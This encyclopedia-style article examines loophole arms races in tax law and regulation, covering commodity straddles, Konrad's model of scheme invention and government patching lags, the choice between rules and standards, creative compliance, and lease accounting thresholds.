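# Loophole arms races in tax law and regulation

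## What a loophole is, and how avoidance differs from evasion

A loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its intended purpose that someone can use while complying with the wording. Tax law supplies the best-known examples, since a taxpayer who finds a gap keeps the money, but bank regulation and many other bodies of rules have loopholes too. A legislature or regulator that learns of a loophole can close it with a patch, a targeted change to the rule. The loophole's users then have a reason to look for another route to the same result, and if they find one, there is a new loophole to close. A loophole arms race is a series of these moves and countermoves.

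Only some ways of paying less tax belong in such a race. Tax evasion means reducing tax by breaking the law, usually by hiding or misstating facts. Tax avoidance means reducing tax through arrangements that the taxpayer discloses and claims are lawful, but that defeat the law's purpose. Ordinary tax planning, which British lawyers also call tax mitigation, reduces tax in a way the legislature intended or at least accepted. PCT Online's *Tax Avoidance*, a chapter of a British practitioners' handbook, adds a fourth category, honest misdeclaration, in which someone files a wrong return through carelessness or error, without the dishonesty that makes evasion a crime.

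The meanings of "avoidance" and "evasion" took a long time to settle. In 1860 an English judge proposed calling the lawful kind "evasion", and lawyers continued to use the word for lawful planning until the 1970s. An old judgment that approves of "evading" a tax may therefore refer to something legal.

### Three cases

Wanting to pay less tax is not enough to make something avoidance. A worker who pays into a pension up to the annual limit and deducts the contribution gets a lower tax bill, which is the purpose of the relief. PCT Online treats this as uncontroversial even when the saver deliberately keeps each year's payment just under the limit.

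A builder who takes £20,000 in cash and leaves it off the tax return is evading tax. Nobody disputes what the statute means, but the tax authority doesn't know about the income. Heitmüller (2024), in *Combatting tax avoidance, the OECD way?*, a study of how developing countries respond to international avoidance, uses this point to distinguish evasion from avoidance. Taxpayers who avoid tax meet their disclosure duties, so besides information, the state needs the legal tools and the skill to argue successfully that the disclosed arrangement is avoidance.

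Circular transactions are hard to classify as avoidance or evasion. Suppose a taxpayer has made a gain of £100,000 on selling a business. An adviser arranges for borrowed money to pass through a chain of companies and return to the lender the same day. One step in the chain produces a loss of £100,000, which the taxpayer claims, and another produces a matching profit that is exempt from tax. Apart from the fees, nobody is richer or poorer, and the taxpayer reports every step. In the British case *Furniss v Dawson*, a judge described people who had "manufactured out of a string of artificial transactions a supposed loss". PCT Online places such self-cancelling steps at the far end of avoidance and calls them tax abuse.

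A court may well hold that the law, correctly applied, gives the taxpayer in the circular scheme no loss to claim, in which case the tax is due. The scheme is still not evasion, because the taxpayer hid nothing. British ministers blurred this distinction when they called certain schemes for disguising pay "illegal"; the tax authority's position was only that the schemes did not work. An authority can defeat avoidance that doesn't work by enforcing existing law, but only a change in the law can stop avoidance that does. Legislatures often have to decide whether to patch the law before the courts have settled whether a scheme works.

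### Why the line is hard to draw

Heitmüller notes that avoidance is usually defined as a tax reduction that the taxpayer intended and the legislature did not mean to allow. An outsider cannot easily verify what a taxpayer intended, so anti-avoidance rules tend to rely on something more objective, often the economic substance of the transaction.

The legislature's intention can be just as hard to establish. Nigeria had an "excess dividend tax", which applied when a company paid out more in dividends than it had earned in taxable profit that year, because such a company might be understating its profit. But a holding company, which collects dividends from its subsidiaries and passes them on, will normally pay out more than its own taxable profit even if it reports that profit correctly. People whom Heitmüller interviewed for a study of Nigeria said that avoiding this tax was a principal reason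 why companies routed payments through entities in low-tax countries. These companies still paid Nigerian corporate income tax on the underlying profits. They avoided a tax that applied to them as written, but it was an anti-avoidance rule that was not meant for them. Heitmüller concludes only that the label "avoidance" may be problematic here.

PCT Online calls the problem intractable except at the extremes. To classify a scheme, one has to ask what parliament would have done had it noticed the point, and there may be no answer, because the policy was never clear or has shifted over time. Later legislation doesn't settle the question, since a statute that stops a practice may show either that the practice was avoidance all along or that parliament changed its mind. Classification is even harder when two countries are involved. A multinational that deducts the same expense in both may be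 using each country's law much as that country intended, and there is no single legislature whose purpose it has defeated.

One consequence is that any count of loopholes, or of schemes closed, depends partly on the person counting.

### Rules as proxies

Loopholes exist because a legislature can rarely write its purpose directly into a rule. An income tax is meant to tax people's gains, but gains on property build up continuously and out of sight, so the law generally taxes them only on a sale, which has a date and a price. In the United States around 1980, a lower rate applied to gains on most assets held for a year or more, with the holding period used as a proxy for long-term investment. Rules like these, whose content is fixed in advance, use something measurable as a proxy for something that matters. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation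 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. A sale at a loss is decent evidence that the seller has become poorer, but once a deduction depends on it, some people will arrange such sales without becoming poorer.

In 1985, the economist Joseph Stiglitz sorted tax avoidance strategies into three kinds. Some shift income between taxpayers, as when a parent in a high bracket gives an income-producing asset to a child in a low one. Others shift income between tax rates, typically by making salary or interest look like a capital gain. The rest shift income between years. Delay saves money even when the tax owed stays the same. At 10 percent interest, a $10,000 tax payment costs $9,091 in today's money if it is put off for one year and $3,855 if it is put off for ten.

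*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) adds a category missing from Stiglitz's scheme. The paper tests language models, one of which devised a new tax strategy. The added category, "legal cleverness", covers uses of the legal text that remove the tax altogether without deferral or arbitrage. The paper classes 21 of its 36 American strategies as legal cleverness, 10 as deferral, 5 as shifting between taxpayers and none as shifting between rates. These proportions are weak evidence about avoidance in general, since 29 of the 36 strategies came from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions. The categories also overlap, as the next example shows.

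### The commodity straddle

A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of a commodity in a stated future month. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long" and gains when the price rises; one who has agreed to sell is "short" and gains when it falls. A straddle combines a long and a short position in the same commodity for different months. Since the prices of March and July silver mostly rise and fall together, one position (or "leg") gains about as much as the other loses.

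The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Background on Commodity Tax Straddles and Explanation of S. 626* (1981), which congressional staff wrote for a Senate hearing, gives a simple example. A taxpayer has a $500 short-term capital gain and wants to keep it off this year's return. The taxpayer opens a straddle with two contracts, one long and one short, priced at about $10,000 each, for which the broker may ask a deposit of as little as $200. Suppose the price then rises by $500, so the short leg shows a loss. In December the taxpayer closes the short leg, deducts the $500 loss, and immediately opens another short contract for a different month to keep the position balanced. In January the taxpayer closes both contracts and reports the $500 gain on the long leg. If the price has moved again in the meantime, the changes in the long leg and the replacement contract roughly cancel.

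| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the other source | +$500 | 0 |
| Real profit or loss on the straddle | 0 | 0 |
| Straddle result for tax, before the 1981 fix | −$500 | +$500 |
| Total taxable gain, before the fix | 0 | +$500 |
| Straddle result for tax, after the fix | 0 | 0 |
| Total taxable gain, after the fix | +$500 | 0 |

A taxpayer willing to wait could also get a lower rate if the leg that gained was the long one. Futures qualified for the long-term rate after only six months, so a gain on a long leg held past that point was taxed as a long-term gain. At the top rates of the time, 70 percent for short-term gains and 28 percent for long-term gains, tax on the $500 fell from $350 to $140 and came due a year later. If the short leg gained instead, the gain stayed short-term, but the taxpayer could defer it again by opening a new straddle.

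Congress had already closed two related gaps. The "wash sale" rule denied a tax loss to anyone who sold shares and bought substantially identical ones within 30 days before or after, but it covered only stock and securities, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had ruled that commodity futures were neither. A 1950 rule on short sales did cover futures. It stopped people from converting short-term gains into long-term ones by holding opposite positions in substantially identical property, but it did not treat contracts for different delivery months as substantially identical, so straddle traders could avoid it by choosing two different months.

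For example, two California property developers, Harry Smith and Herbert Jacobson, each had a large short-term gain in 1973. Both went to the brokers Merrill Lynch, which had a "Tax Straddle Department". The account form for one of them included the note "This will be an 85K tax straddle thru N.Y." The department bought and sold silver contracts for them on August 7 and switched the losing legs two days later. Each man claimed a loss of $95,424 for 1973. In February 1974 the department closed the remaining positions, which by its calculation left each man with a gain of $90,342 to report for that year. The straddle cost each of them $5,082, including $4,032 in commission and exchange fees.

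Most of that loss came from the prices the broker chose to record, not from the silver market. The exchange let people who traded straddles after hours assign to each leg any price at which that month's contract had traded during the day, as long as the difference between the legs was correct. The broker assigned the highest possible prices on the day of purchase and the lowest possible on the day of sale. At closing prices, the loss would have been $5,754. If the broker had made the opposite choices, the same trades would have gained $756.

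The IRS challenged the deductions, and Judge Nims of the US Tax Court ruled on them in *Smith v. Commissioner* in 1982. He rejected the assigned prices and cut each loss to $5,754. He then disallowed that too, because the law allowed such losses only in a transaction entered into for profit, and the broker's own best case for Jacobson had been a $3,000 gain against roughly $4,000 in commissions. But Nims refused the IRS's main request, to treat the two legs as one investment and postpone the loss until the gain was realized. He reasoned that different months' prices do not move exactly together, and that many other pairs of investments also move nearly in parallel. He asked, "How nearly parallel is too nearly parallel?" and thought Congress should decide.

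Winning a case on motive is of limited use to a tax authority, because motive is a question of fact and the next taxpayer may bring better evidence. Smith and Jacobson had the burden of proving that they hoped for a profit, and they failed. The Joint Committee on Taxation described how advisers and their clients responded after the IRS published its position on silver straddles in 1977. Some advisers arranged multiple trades that were hard to audit, to give more evidence of a profit motive. Some clients moved from silver, the subject of the ruling, to gold and Treasury bills. Where a company already used futures in its business, auditors might be unable to tell the tax-motivated trades from the rest.

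By the time of the Smith decision, the U.S. Congress had changed the law for later trades through the *Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981*. Section 1092 of the Internal Revenue Code allows a loss on one position only to the extent that it exceeds the unrecognised gain on any offsetting position. The unrecognised gain is what the taxpayer would report if they sold that position at its market value on the last business day of the year. The rest of the loss carries over to the next year and is subject to the same test. A taxpayer with a loss of $500 and an unrecognised gain of $480 can deduct $20 now and carry $480 forward. The calculation does not depend on the taxpayer's motive, although the section exempts genuine hedging by businesses.

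Under section 1092, two positions are offsetting if holding one substantially reduces the risk of loss on the other, whether or not the property is of the same kind, so switching from silver to gold does not avoid the rule. The Internal Revenue Code also presumes that positions are offsetting if, for example, a seller marketed them that way, under whatever name, or the deposit required for the pair is lower than the sum of the deposits for each alone. The deposit test looks hard to manipulate. The exchange in the Smith case required $2,000 for a single silver contract and $250 for a straddle, and it set those amounts to protect against default, without regard to taxes.

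The U.S. Code's *Section 1256 contracts marked to market* exempts straddles made up entirely of exchange-traded futures, like those of Smith and Jacobson, from section 1092. It instead taxes each contract as if the holder had sold it at the end of the year. The December loss then offsets the gain on the other leg in the same return, which gives the result in the last two rows of the table. The section also treats 60 percent of any gain or loss as long-term and 40 percent as short-term, however long the taxpayer held the contract, so holding it for six months no longer helps.

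The 1981 rules also had gaps, since they left out stock options and certain stock. Congress repealed that exception in a 1984 Act, whose straddle provisions are listed in Tax Notes. The Code still exempts some pairings of shares with options to buy them if the option has more than 30 days to run, its exercise price is not too far below the share's market price, and other conditions are met.

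## Why closing one scheme can produce another

Substitution is the move from a closed avoidance route to one that is still open, as when the straddle traders switched from silver to gold or Treasury bills. Substitution is common enough in Britain that a 2021 House of Commons Library briefing, quoted by Investment International, called the cycle of schemes, legislation and further schemes an "arms race".

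Closing one scheme should lead to another when four conditions hold: people still have a reason to avoid the tax, another way to avoid it exists, finding it costs less than it brings in, and the authority reacts too late to take the gain away. The arms race stops if any of these conditions fails.

### The four premises

Most fixes leave the incentive to avoid tax in place. In *Avoidance Policies*, Ulph calls a difference in tax between two very similar activities a "tax wedge" and notes that there may be many ways to exploit the same wedge. Britain, for example, charges National Insurance on earned income but not on unearned income. Banning one method of disguising pay doesn't change that difference, so employers still have a reason to look for another. If parliament removed the difference, every scheme built on it would become pointless, including those nobody has found yet. But parliament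 would also lose whatever the difference was meant to achieve.

Other ways to avoid a tax are plentiful in some areas of law and scarce in others. Konrad (2017), in *Dynamics of the market for corporate tax-avoidance advice*, expects a very large supply of schemes in international tax, because a scheme can combine the laws of several countries with the treaties between them. The "double Irish with a Dutch sandwich", for example, typically used a parent company in a high-tax country, two companies in Ireland, one in the Netherlands and one in a tax haven. Where no other scheme is available, closing the existing one ends the avoidance, even if people still want to avoid the tax. Where the remaining schemes are worse, some taxpayers give up and others switch. Ulph treats these as separate effects of a policy, since a taxpayer who switches may cost the government more or less than before.

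The cost of searching for a new loophole matters because someone has to pay it in advance. A taxpayer searching alone compares the cost with their own tax saving. An adviser compares it with the fees, which are only part of the tax saved but can come from many clients. If the search would cost more than it would return, the remaining loopholes go unused, and anything that later makes searching cheaper can restart the arms race.

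A legislature often learns about a scheme only because people are using it, and it rarely recovers the tax they have already saved. *On the Timeliness of Tax Reform* (Hines, 2002) examines 238 provisions of the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 for which congressional staff had published reasons. Excessive avoidance was an important reason for 83 of them. Of these, 69 took effect immediately but did not change past tax bills, 9 also let existing users keep their benefits, and only 5 applied retroactively. If the tax authority could block a scheme before its first use, or recover all the tax saved, nobody would pay to invent one. But Hines thinks routine retroactive changes would do more harm than good, because people who feared them might hold back from ordinary business.

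### Konrad's model

Konrad (2021) turns these premises into a game with three players: a leading adviser who can invent schemes, a follower who can only copy them, and a government. Each period has three steps.

1. The leader decides whether to spend an amount *e* on inventing a new scheme. The attempt always succeeds.
2. The government decides whether to spend an amount λ on a law that bans every scheme invented at least *k* periods ago. The number *k* is the government's lag.
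3. The advisers set their prices, and client firms either buy a scheme or pay their tax.

The follower can copy a scheme for free, but not until the period after it is invented. All schemes work equally well, and supplying one to an additional client costs nothing.

Each client firm owes tax of 1. Avoidance is more awkward for some firms than for others, perhaps because a scheme needs a corporate structure that suits some businesses badly. Konrad spreads the firms evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, where the firm at point *x* bears a transaction cost of *x* if it uses a scheme. At a price of *p*, that firm buys if *p* + *x* is less than 1, so a share 1 − *p* of firms buys.

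Suppose only the leader has a scheme to sell. Its income, *p*(1 − *p*), is highest at the monopoly price of *p* = 1/2, where the slope, 1 − 2*p*, is zero. At that price, the firm at 0.2 pays 0.7 in total to avoid the tax of 1. The firm at 0.7 would pay 1.2, so it pays the tax instead. Half the firms avoid the tax, the government collects 1/2, and the leader earns 1/4 − *e*.

If the follower has a scheme too, the two advisers undercut each other until their schemes are free. Every firm then avoids the tax, and the government collects nothing.

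Konrad assumes that *e* is below 1/4, so that a period of monopoly pays for the invention, and that λ is below 1/2. The outcome then depends on the lag.

With *k* = 0, the government can ban a scheme in the period of its invention, before anyone has used it. The leader knows this and invents nothing, so all firms pay their tax and the government doesn't have to legislate.

With *k* = 1, the government can ban last period's scheme just as the follower becomes able to copy it, but it cannot yet ban this period's. So in every period, the leader invents a new scheme and the government bans the previous one.

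With *k* = 2, the follower can copy a scheme one period before the government can ban it. In odd periods, the government bans the old scheme and the leader sells a new one at the monopoly price. In even periods, both advisers offer that scheme for free, and the leader doesn't invent another, because a new scheme would have to compete with the free one.

| | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2, odd periods | *k* = 2, even periods |
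|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scheme | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price of a scheme | None on sale | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of firms avoiding | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Government revenue, net of legislating | 1 | 1/2 − λ | 1/2 − λ | 0 |
| Leader's profit | 0 | 1/4 − *e* | 1/4 − *e* | 0 |

With a lag of two (*k* = 2), the government nets an average of 1/4 − λ/2 per period over its two-period cycle, where λ is the cost of a ban. If a ban costs 0.1, this average is 0.2, compared with 0.4 per period with a lag of one and 1 with no lag.

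### Why the leading adviser gains from bans

With a lag of one, the government never gets ahead of the leading adviser, but it should still keep banning schemes because bans make avoidance more expensive. A ban removes the old scheme, which both advisers would otherwise offer for free, and leaves only the new one, which costs 1/2. At that price, half the firms prefer to pay their tax, so revenue rises from 0 to 1/2.

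The leader gains for the same reason, since the ban removes its competition. It would choose a lag of one, which lets it earn a monopoly profit in every period. At a lag of two it earns that profit only every second period, and at a lag of zero it never does. In an intermediate version of the paper, Konrad (2018) suggests that innovative advisers may therefore inform the regulator about schemes to shorten the delay, though not to eliminate it. Disclosure rules also aim to shorten the lag, and could benefit the same advisers if they don't eliminate it.

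The revenue gain depends on the leader charging everyone the same price. If it could see each firm's transaction cost *x* and charge that firm slightly less than 1 − *x*, every firm would buy. The government would collect nothing, and a ban would cost λ for no return. Curry, Hill and Parisi (2007) saw this danger in patents on tax schemes, which would also create monopolies. A patent holder who charged each buyer the most that buyer would pay would spread the scheme to everyone and have the strongest possible reason to look for more schemes. Their paper, *Creating Failures in the Market for Tax Planning*, treats considerable price discrimination as plausible because advisers may well be able to work out what a scheme is worth to a client.

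### Closing loopholes slowly or selectively

In Konrad's model, the government cares only about revenue minus the cost of legislating. Other economists also count what taxpayers and advisers spend on avoidance, and including that spending can make it better to leave a loophole open. In an extreme example from Hines, taxpayers cut their tax by 20 percent whatever the government does. Closing the easy loopholes then raises no money and only makes people spend more on finding hard ones.

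In a less extreme case, Hines considers a company in a competitive industry that could spend *e* to find a scheme that saves *h* on each unit it produces. If its rivals can copy the scheme immediately, competition passes the saving on to customers and the company gains nothing, so it doesn't search. But if the government quickly reacts to each scheme by forbidding anyone else to adopt it, the inventor keeps the whole saving, which gives the company an incentive to search whenever *h* times its output exceeds *e*.

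Konrad's leader needs no such help with its first scheme. Because copying takes a period, the leader earns 1/4 − *e* from that scheme even if the government never bans anything. After that, every firm avoids tax for free. Leaving schemes open deters invention only where rivals copy so fast that the inventor has no useful head start. The time copying takes probably differs between a scheme advertised to thousands of people and one that an adviser shows to a few clients in confidence.

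Patience may reduce the search for schemes, but it also lets existing ones spread. In another of Hines's models, exactly one of several identical firms finds a scheme of fixed value, and the others get part of the benefit by copying it. If the corporate tax rate is 35 percent and each dollar of tax raised has an economic cost of 25 cents, the government in the model should allow copying when there are fewer than seven firms and suppress it when there are more. Hines warns against taking this sharp threshold literally.

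Curry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A second loophole is usually worth less than the first because it shelters some of the same income. Closing existing loopholes therefore makes taxpayers search harder for others. On this argument, the government should narrow some loopholes without closing them entirely, even if it could find and close them all. The argument holds only if closing loopholes makes taxpayers search much harder. Curry and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, whereas a loophole left partly open is certain to lose revenue.

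In a later paper, *Institutional flexibility in tax law and enforcement*, Carbonara, Curry and colleagues (2024) model whether auditors should pursue all schemes equally or concentrate on some. A single adviser sells a large scheme to clients who gain a lot from avoidance and a small one to clients who gain less. Because the adviser can't tell the two groups apart, it has to design and price the schemes so that each group picks the intended one. Auditing everyone makes both schemes smaller and cheaper. Auditing only users of the large scheme lets the adviser restore the small one to its original size, which is a form of substitution, but the authority can then spend its whole budget on the clients who avoid most. Targeting the large scheme can be the better policy when the budget is small and there are many taxpayers.

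If the authority audits the large scheme heavily enough, its price falls so far that the second group wants it too, and the adviser can no longer sell two different schemes. The adviser may then sell everyone a scheme suited to the second group, sell everyone the heavily audited scheme, or serve only the first group. Carbonara and colleagues conclude that the first two outcomes are worse for society than auditing everyone equally, and that the last is better. An authority would struggle to predict which outcome would follow.

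### When promoters cut their prices

Tax authorities also fight schemes in court. *Marketed tax avoidance* (Li, Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen, 2023) models these court challenges for schemes that firms called promoters design and sell widely to people on middle incomes. A typical British scheme pays workers through an offshore trust, as "loans" they never repay. In the model, promoters pay a fixed cost to enter the market and charge each client a minimum fee or a price per pound of tax avoided, whichever is more. If the authority wins in court, clients have to pay the tax and don't get their fee back, but they owe no fine.

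In the model, when the authority becomes more likely to win a challenge, promoters cut their prices and clients avoid as much tax as before. Promoters can do this because passing another pound through an existing scheme costs them almost nothing. Take a client with an income of £100,000 and a tax bill of £30,000. If the chance of a successful challenge rises from 15 to 30 percent, the paper's formula lowers the price from about 78 pence to 60 pence per pound avoided, and the client still avoids the full £30,000. Actual prices seem to be much lower. Li and colleagues cite a parliamentary report that puts them at up to 20 pence, but argue that the result still holds, because clients who avoid all their tax at the predicted price would also do so at a lower one.

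Stronger enforcement drives out the poorest clients, for whom the minimum fee stops being worthwhile, but the clients with the most tax to avoid stay. Avoidance drops to zero in a single step, and only when the market can no longer cover even one promoter's fixed costs. An authority could therefore win more and more cases for years, see little change in the amount avoided, and still be getting closer to shutting the market down. Li and colleagues doubt that litigation alone can reach that point and suggest also raising promoters' fixed costs, for instance by requiring expensive operating permits.

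### What the models leave out

In Konrad's model, the leader never runs out of loopholes, and each costs the same to find. These assumptions make the race at *k* = 1 permanent. If the cost, *e*, rose as the leader used up the easy finds, the leader would stop inventing once *e* passed 1/4, and one more ban would restore full compliance. Curry and colleagues expect the number of undiscovered methods to shrink while the law stays the same, but they note that changes in the law create new ones. A patch may therefore add loopholes, which never happens in Konrad's model. Li and colleagues make the opposite simplification by having all promoters exploit one loophole, so a single court victory closes every scheme and no new ones appear.

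Konrad also assumes that bans catch every old scheme, cost the same each time and hurt nobody else. Real anti-avoidance rules can hurt others, as Nigeria's excess dividend tax did when it fell on holding companies that had reported their profits correctly. Konrad argues that adding chance or imperfect information would complicate the results without overturning them. Adding a second inventor looks more serious, because two advisers with equally good new schemes in the same period would compete the price down to zero, eliminating both the monopoly profit and the revenue gain.

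### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence in a patching race can mean that fewer new schemes appear, that the government loses less revenue, or that the remaining losses are too small to justify another patch.

These measures can conflict, as they do in Konrad's model. When the lag increases from one period to two, half as many new schemes appear, but the average share of tax lost rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A count of new schemes in an even period would be zero, although every firm was avoiding its tax. A government that stops patching may also still face large losses, because the patches may be too expensive. If a ban cost 0.6 and the leader had a replacement ready, the government would lose money by banning the old scheme, even if every firm was using it.

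Carbonara and colleagues cite a 2008 paper in which the economist Dhammika Dharmapala suggested that the United States had succeeded in clamping down on tax shelters, but he found little evidence that it was collecting more revenue.

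## Precise rules and broad standards

In Konrad's model, a ban covers only schemes that already exist, so the leading adviser can always sell a new one. A legislature could instead prohibit a class of results in general terms and let courts or officials decide later which schemes produce those results. Lawyers, economists and accountants disagree about whether this stops the arms race or only shifts it to disputes over what those terms mean.

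### Rules, standards and their costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content a court or official decides afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 60" is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter. A rule can be one number or fill hundreds of pages, and a judge applying a standard may consider two facts or two hundred. Bank regulators who set risk weights and developers who write principles for AI models face the same choice between rules and standards.

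A rule costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but it costs less to apply. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and courts have to decide the cases that reach them. The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule saves $900 per case, so it recovers its extra $900,000 drafting cost after 1,000 cases. If the question comes up only ten times, the standard is far cheaper.

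Rules also produce errors that a well-applied standard would avoid. For example, investors must hold an asset for more than a year to get the lower American tax rate on gains. An investor who buys shares for retirement but sells them after eleven months to pay a hospital bill loses the lower rate. The rule is under-inclusive because it leaves out someone it was meant to help. It is also over-inclusive because a speculator can get the lower rate by waiting a few weeks longer to sell. Extending the holding period to two years would exclude more speculators, but also more genuine investors.

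### Why rare errors become common

Lawmakers could tolerate such errors if they were rare. But David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers make them common by looking for the cases a rule gets wrong and rearranging their affairs to fit them.

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer for one transaction in 10,000, and each mistake costs the government $5,000. With ten million transactions a year, the government loses $5 million, which may not justify a longer statute. If advisers then recast one transaction in a hundred into the form the rule gets wrong, the loss rises to $500 million. Use of the commodity straddle grew this way once brokers sold it as a tax product.

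Kaplow's reasoning about frequency works differently under these conditions. A drafter of tax rules can't ignore an unusual transaction just because few people use it, since omitting it may make it popular. The rules therefore have to cover many unusual transactions in advance, and they grow longer. Kaplow (1997) accepts in *General Characteristics of Rules* that complexity may be unavoidable in tax because people devise schemes around simple commands. A standard doesn't have to address an unusual transaction until someone tries it. If taxpayers expect to lose, few will try, and expensive case-by-case decisions will seldom be needed. Weisbach's argument depends on that expectation. Where courts apply a standard timidly or unpredictably, a scheme may still be worth trying.

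### Creative compliance

The socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan use the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its policy. They studied it by interviewing lawyers, accountants and regulators. McBarnet writes in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) that people who practise it search the law for gaps, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions they can narrowly avoid meeting.

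When the British government proposed charging value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company without moving them from the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business, and sold the institutions hot water, which carried no VAT. Employers in the financial sector avoided National Insurance by paying bonuses in shares. When Parliament extended the charge to payment in commodities traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which was just as easy to turn into cash but wasn't traded on such an exchange.

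Creative compliance also occurs well outside tax. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. In the 1980s, well-known companies set up "orphan subsidiaries" that met neither test. Company A would take half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. With three directors on each side, A could outvote the bank six to three while keeping B's borrowing out of its group accounts.

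Strict enforcement of the definition of a subsidiary had encouraged the use of orphan subsidiaries. In the Argyll case of 1981, a court convicted directors for including in their group accounts a company they had not finished buying, although they argued that they already controlled it. The Department of Trade then announced that companies had to follow the definitions strictly. Advisers could now argue that directors were obliged to leave an orphan subsidiary out of the group accounts.

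The Companies Act 1989 replaced the definition with a broader one based on whether the parent had a "participating interest" and actually exercised control. Parliament refused to define these words further. Some companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", owned equally with a partner, and claimed that neither owner actually exercised control. McBarnet takes this as evidence that general wording is also vulnerable to creative compliance. Still, companies may have had to give up more to use the new device, since the owner of an orphan subsidiary kept full control, whereas a company in a genuine deadlock had to share it equally.

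### Can a vague standard be more certain?

The usual defence of rules is that people can know in advance what they mean. In *Rules and principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, accepts this where the regulated activity is simple and stable and involves little money. He argues that principles tend to give more certainty where the activity is complex and changing and involves large economic interests. Rules in such fields multiply, conflict and fall out of date, and people with enough at stake will pay to exploit each inconsistency. He expects principles to give even more certainty when regulators and the people they regulate discuss them regularly and come to a shared understanding.

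The best evidence that officials can apply vague words consistently comes from nursing homes. In 1987, Australia introduced 31 standards so broad that critics called them "motherhood statements". One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another concerned a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested whether an experienced nurse and a government team of two or three would rate homes the same way. The nurse and the team visited each home at the same time but did not discuss the standards with each other during the visit. Both then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Only one of the homes approached for the sample of 50 refused.

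The two sides gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after comparing notes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On 12 of the standards, fewer than half the homes passed, and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes. This matters because agreement figures can mislead when nearly every home passes, since two raters who always choose "met" will agree by default.

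Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States, where the regulations were far more detailed. They were embarrassed by the Australian standards when they began the project, but by the end they were convinced that Australian ratings were much more reliable. They argue that making each part of a body of law more precise can make the whole less reliable, because an inspector with a very long list of items can check only some of them carefully, and a colleague may check others.

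The study has limits as a guide to tax. The ratings agreed within each of two states, but the researchers suspected serious differences between states. More importantly, they measured whether officials agreed about homes as they found them. Nursing homes have some reason to look better than they are, but they don't usually hire lawyers to help them meet the wording of a standard like "homelike" without meeting its purpose.

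### The 90 percent test for leases

Lease accounting is a harder test, because companies could design the contracts they reported. A company that borrows to buy an aircraft shows the debt on its balance sheet, and one that leases the same aircraft for most of its working life takes on much the same obligation. In 1976, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board therefore required companies to report some leases, called capital leases, as if they had bought the asset with a loan. Companies reported all other leases, called operating leases, only as yearly rent and disclosed the future payments in the notes.

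A lease was a capital lease if it transferred ownership by the end of the term, let the lessee buy the asset at a bargain price, lasted for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, or required payments with a present value of at least 90 percent of the asset's value. Suppose a machine is worth $1 million and has a useful life of eight years. A company leases it for five years, pays at the end of each year, and discounts the payments at 8 percent.

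| | Rent of $226,000 a year | Rent of $225,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of payments | $902,000 | $898,000 |
| Share of the machine's value | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Liability on the balance sheet, 1976 test | $902,000 | 0 |
| Liability on the balance sheet, 2019 standards | $902,000 | $898,000 |

Cutting the rent by $1,000 a year removed a liability of $902,000. The company could get the same result without changing the rent if it could justify a discount rate of 9 percent, which lowers the present value to 87.9 percent of the machine's value. Lessors and lessees could also arrange for an insurer to guarantee what the machine would be worth at the end of the lease. The guarantee counted towards the lessor's 90 percent threshold but not the lessee's, so the lessor could treat the machine as sold while the lessee treated it as rented.

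Companies began to adjust within a few years. In *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards*, Eugene Imhoff and Jacob Thomas (1988) found that American companies moved from capital leases to operating leases and other kinds of finance after the 1976 standard. In 2005, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases. Nobody knows how much of that came from contracts written to fail the tests, since an ordinary two-year office lease also falls far below the 90 percent threshold.

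Companies also kept large leases off their balance sheets under the international standard of the time, which relied on a principle instead of a percentage. It classified a lease by whether it transferred "substantially all the risks and rewards" of ownership, but accountants often used 90 percent as a working test of "substantially all". When the International Accounting Standards Board published its replacement in 2016, it estimated that listed companies under the two systems had combined lease commitments of around $3.3 trillion, with more than 85 percent of that off their balance sheets.

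The new standards, which took effect for most listed companies in 2019, largely removed the distinction that companies had been exploiting. A lessee now reports a liability for almost any lease longer than twelve months, whichever side of 90 percent it falls on. The American version still uses the old categories to determine how the cost appears in the income statement, and still allows 90 percent as a reasonable guide for telling them apart. Ulph's point about tax wedges applies here too, because companies have little reason to disguise one arrangement as another when similar arrangements get similar treatment.

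The standards still exempt short leases, exclude service contracts, and leave rent that depends on sales out of the liability. A shop that pays a fixed $200,000 a year for five years reports a liability of about $799,000 at a discount rate of 8 percent. If it instead pays $100,000 a year plus 5 percent of sales, and expects annual sales of $2 million, it reports about $399,000 for the same expected rent. But the landlord now shares the risk of a bad year, so the parties have changed the economics of the deal as well as its description.

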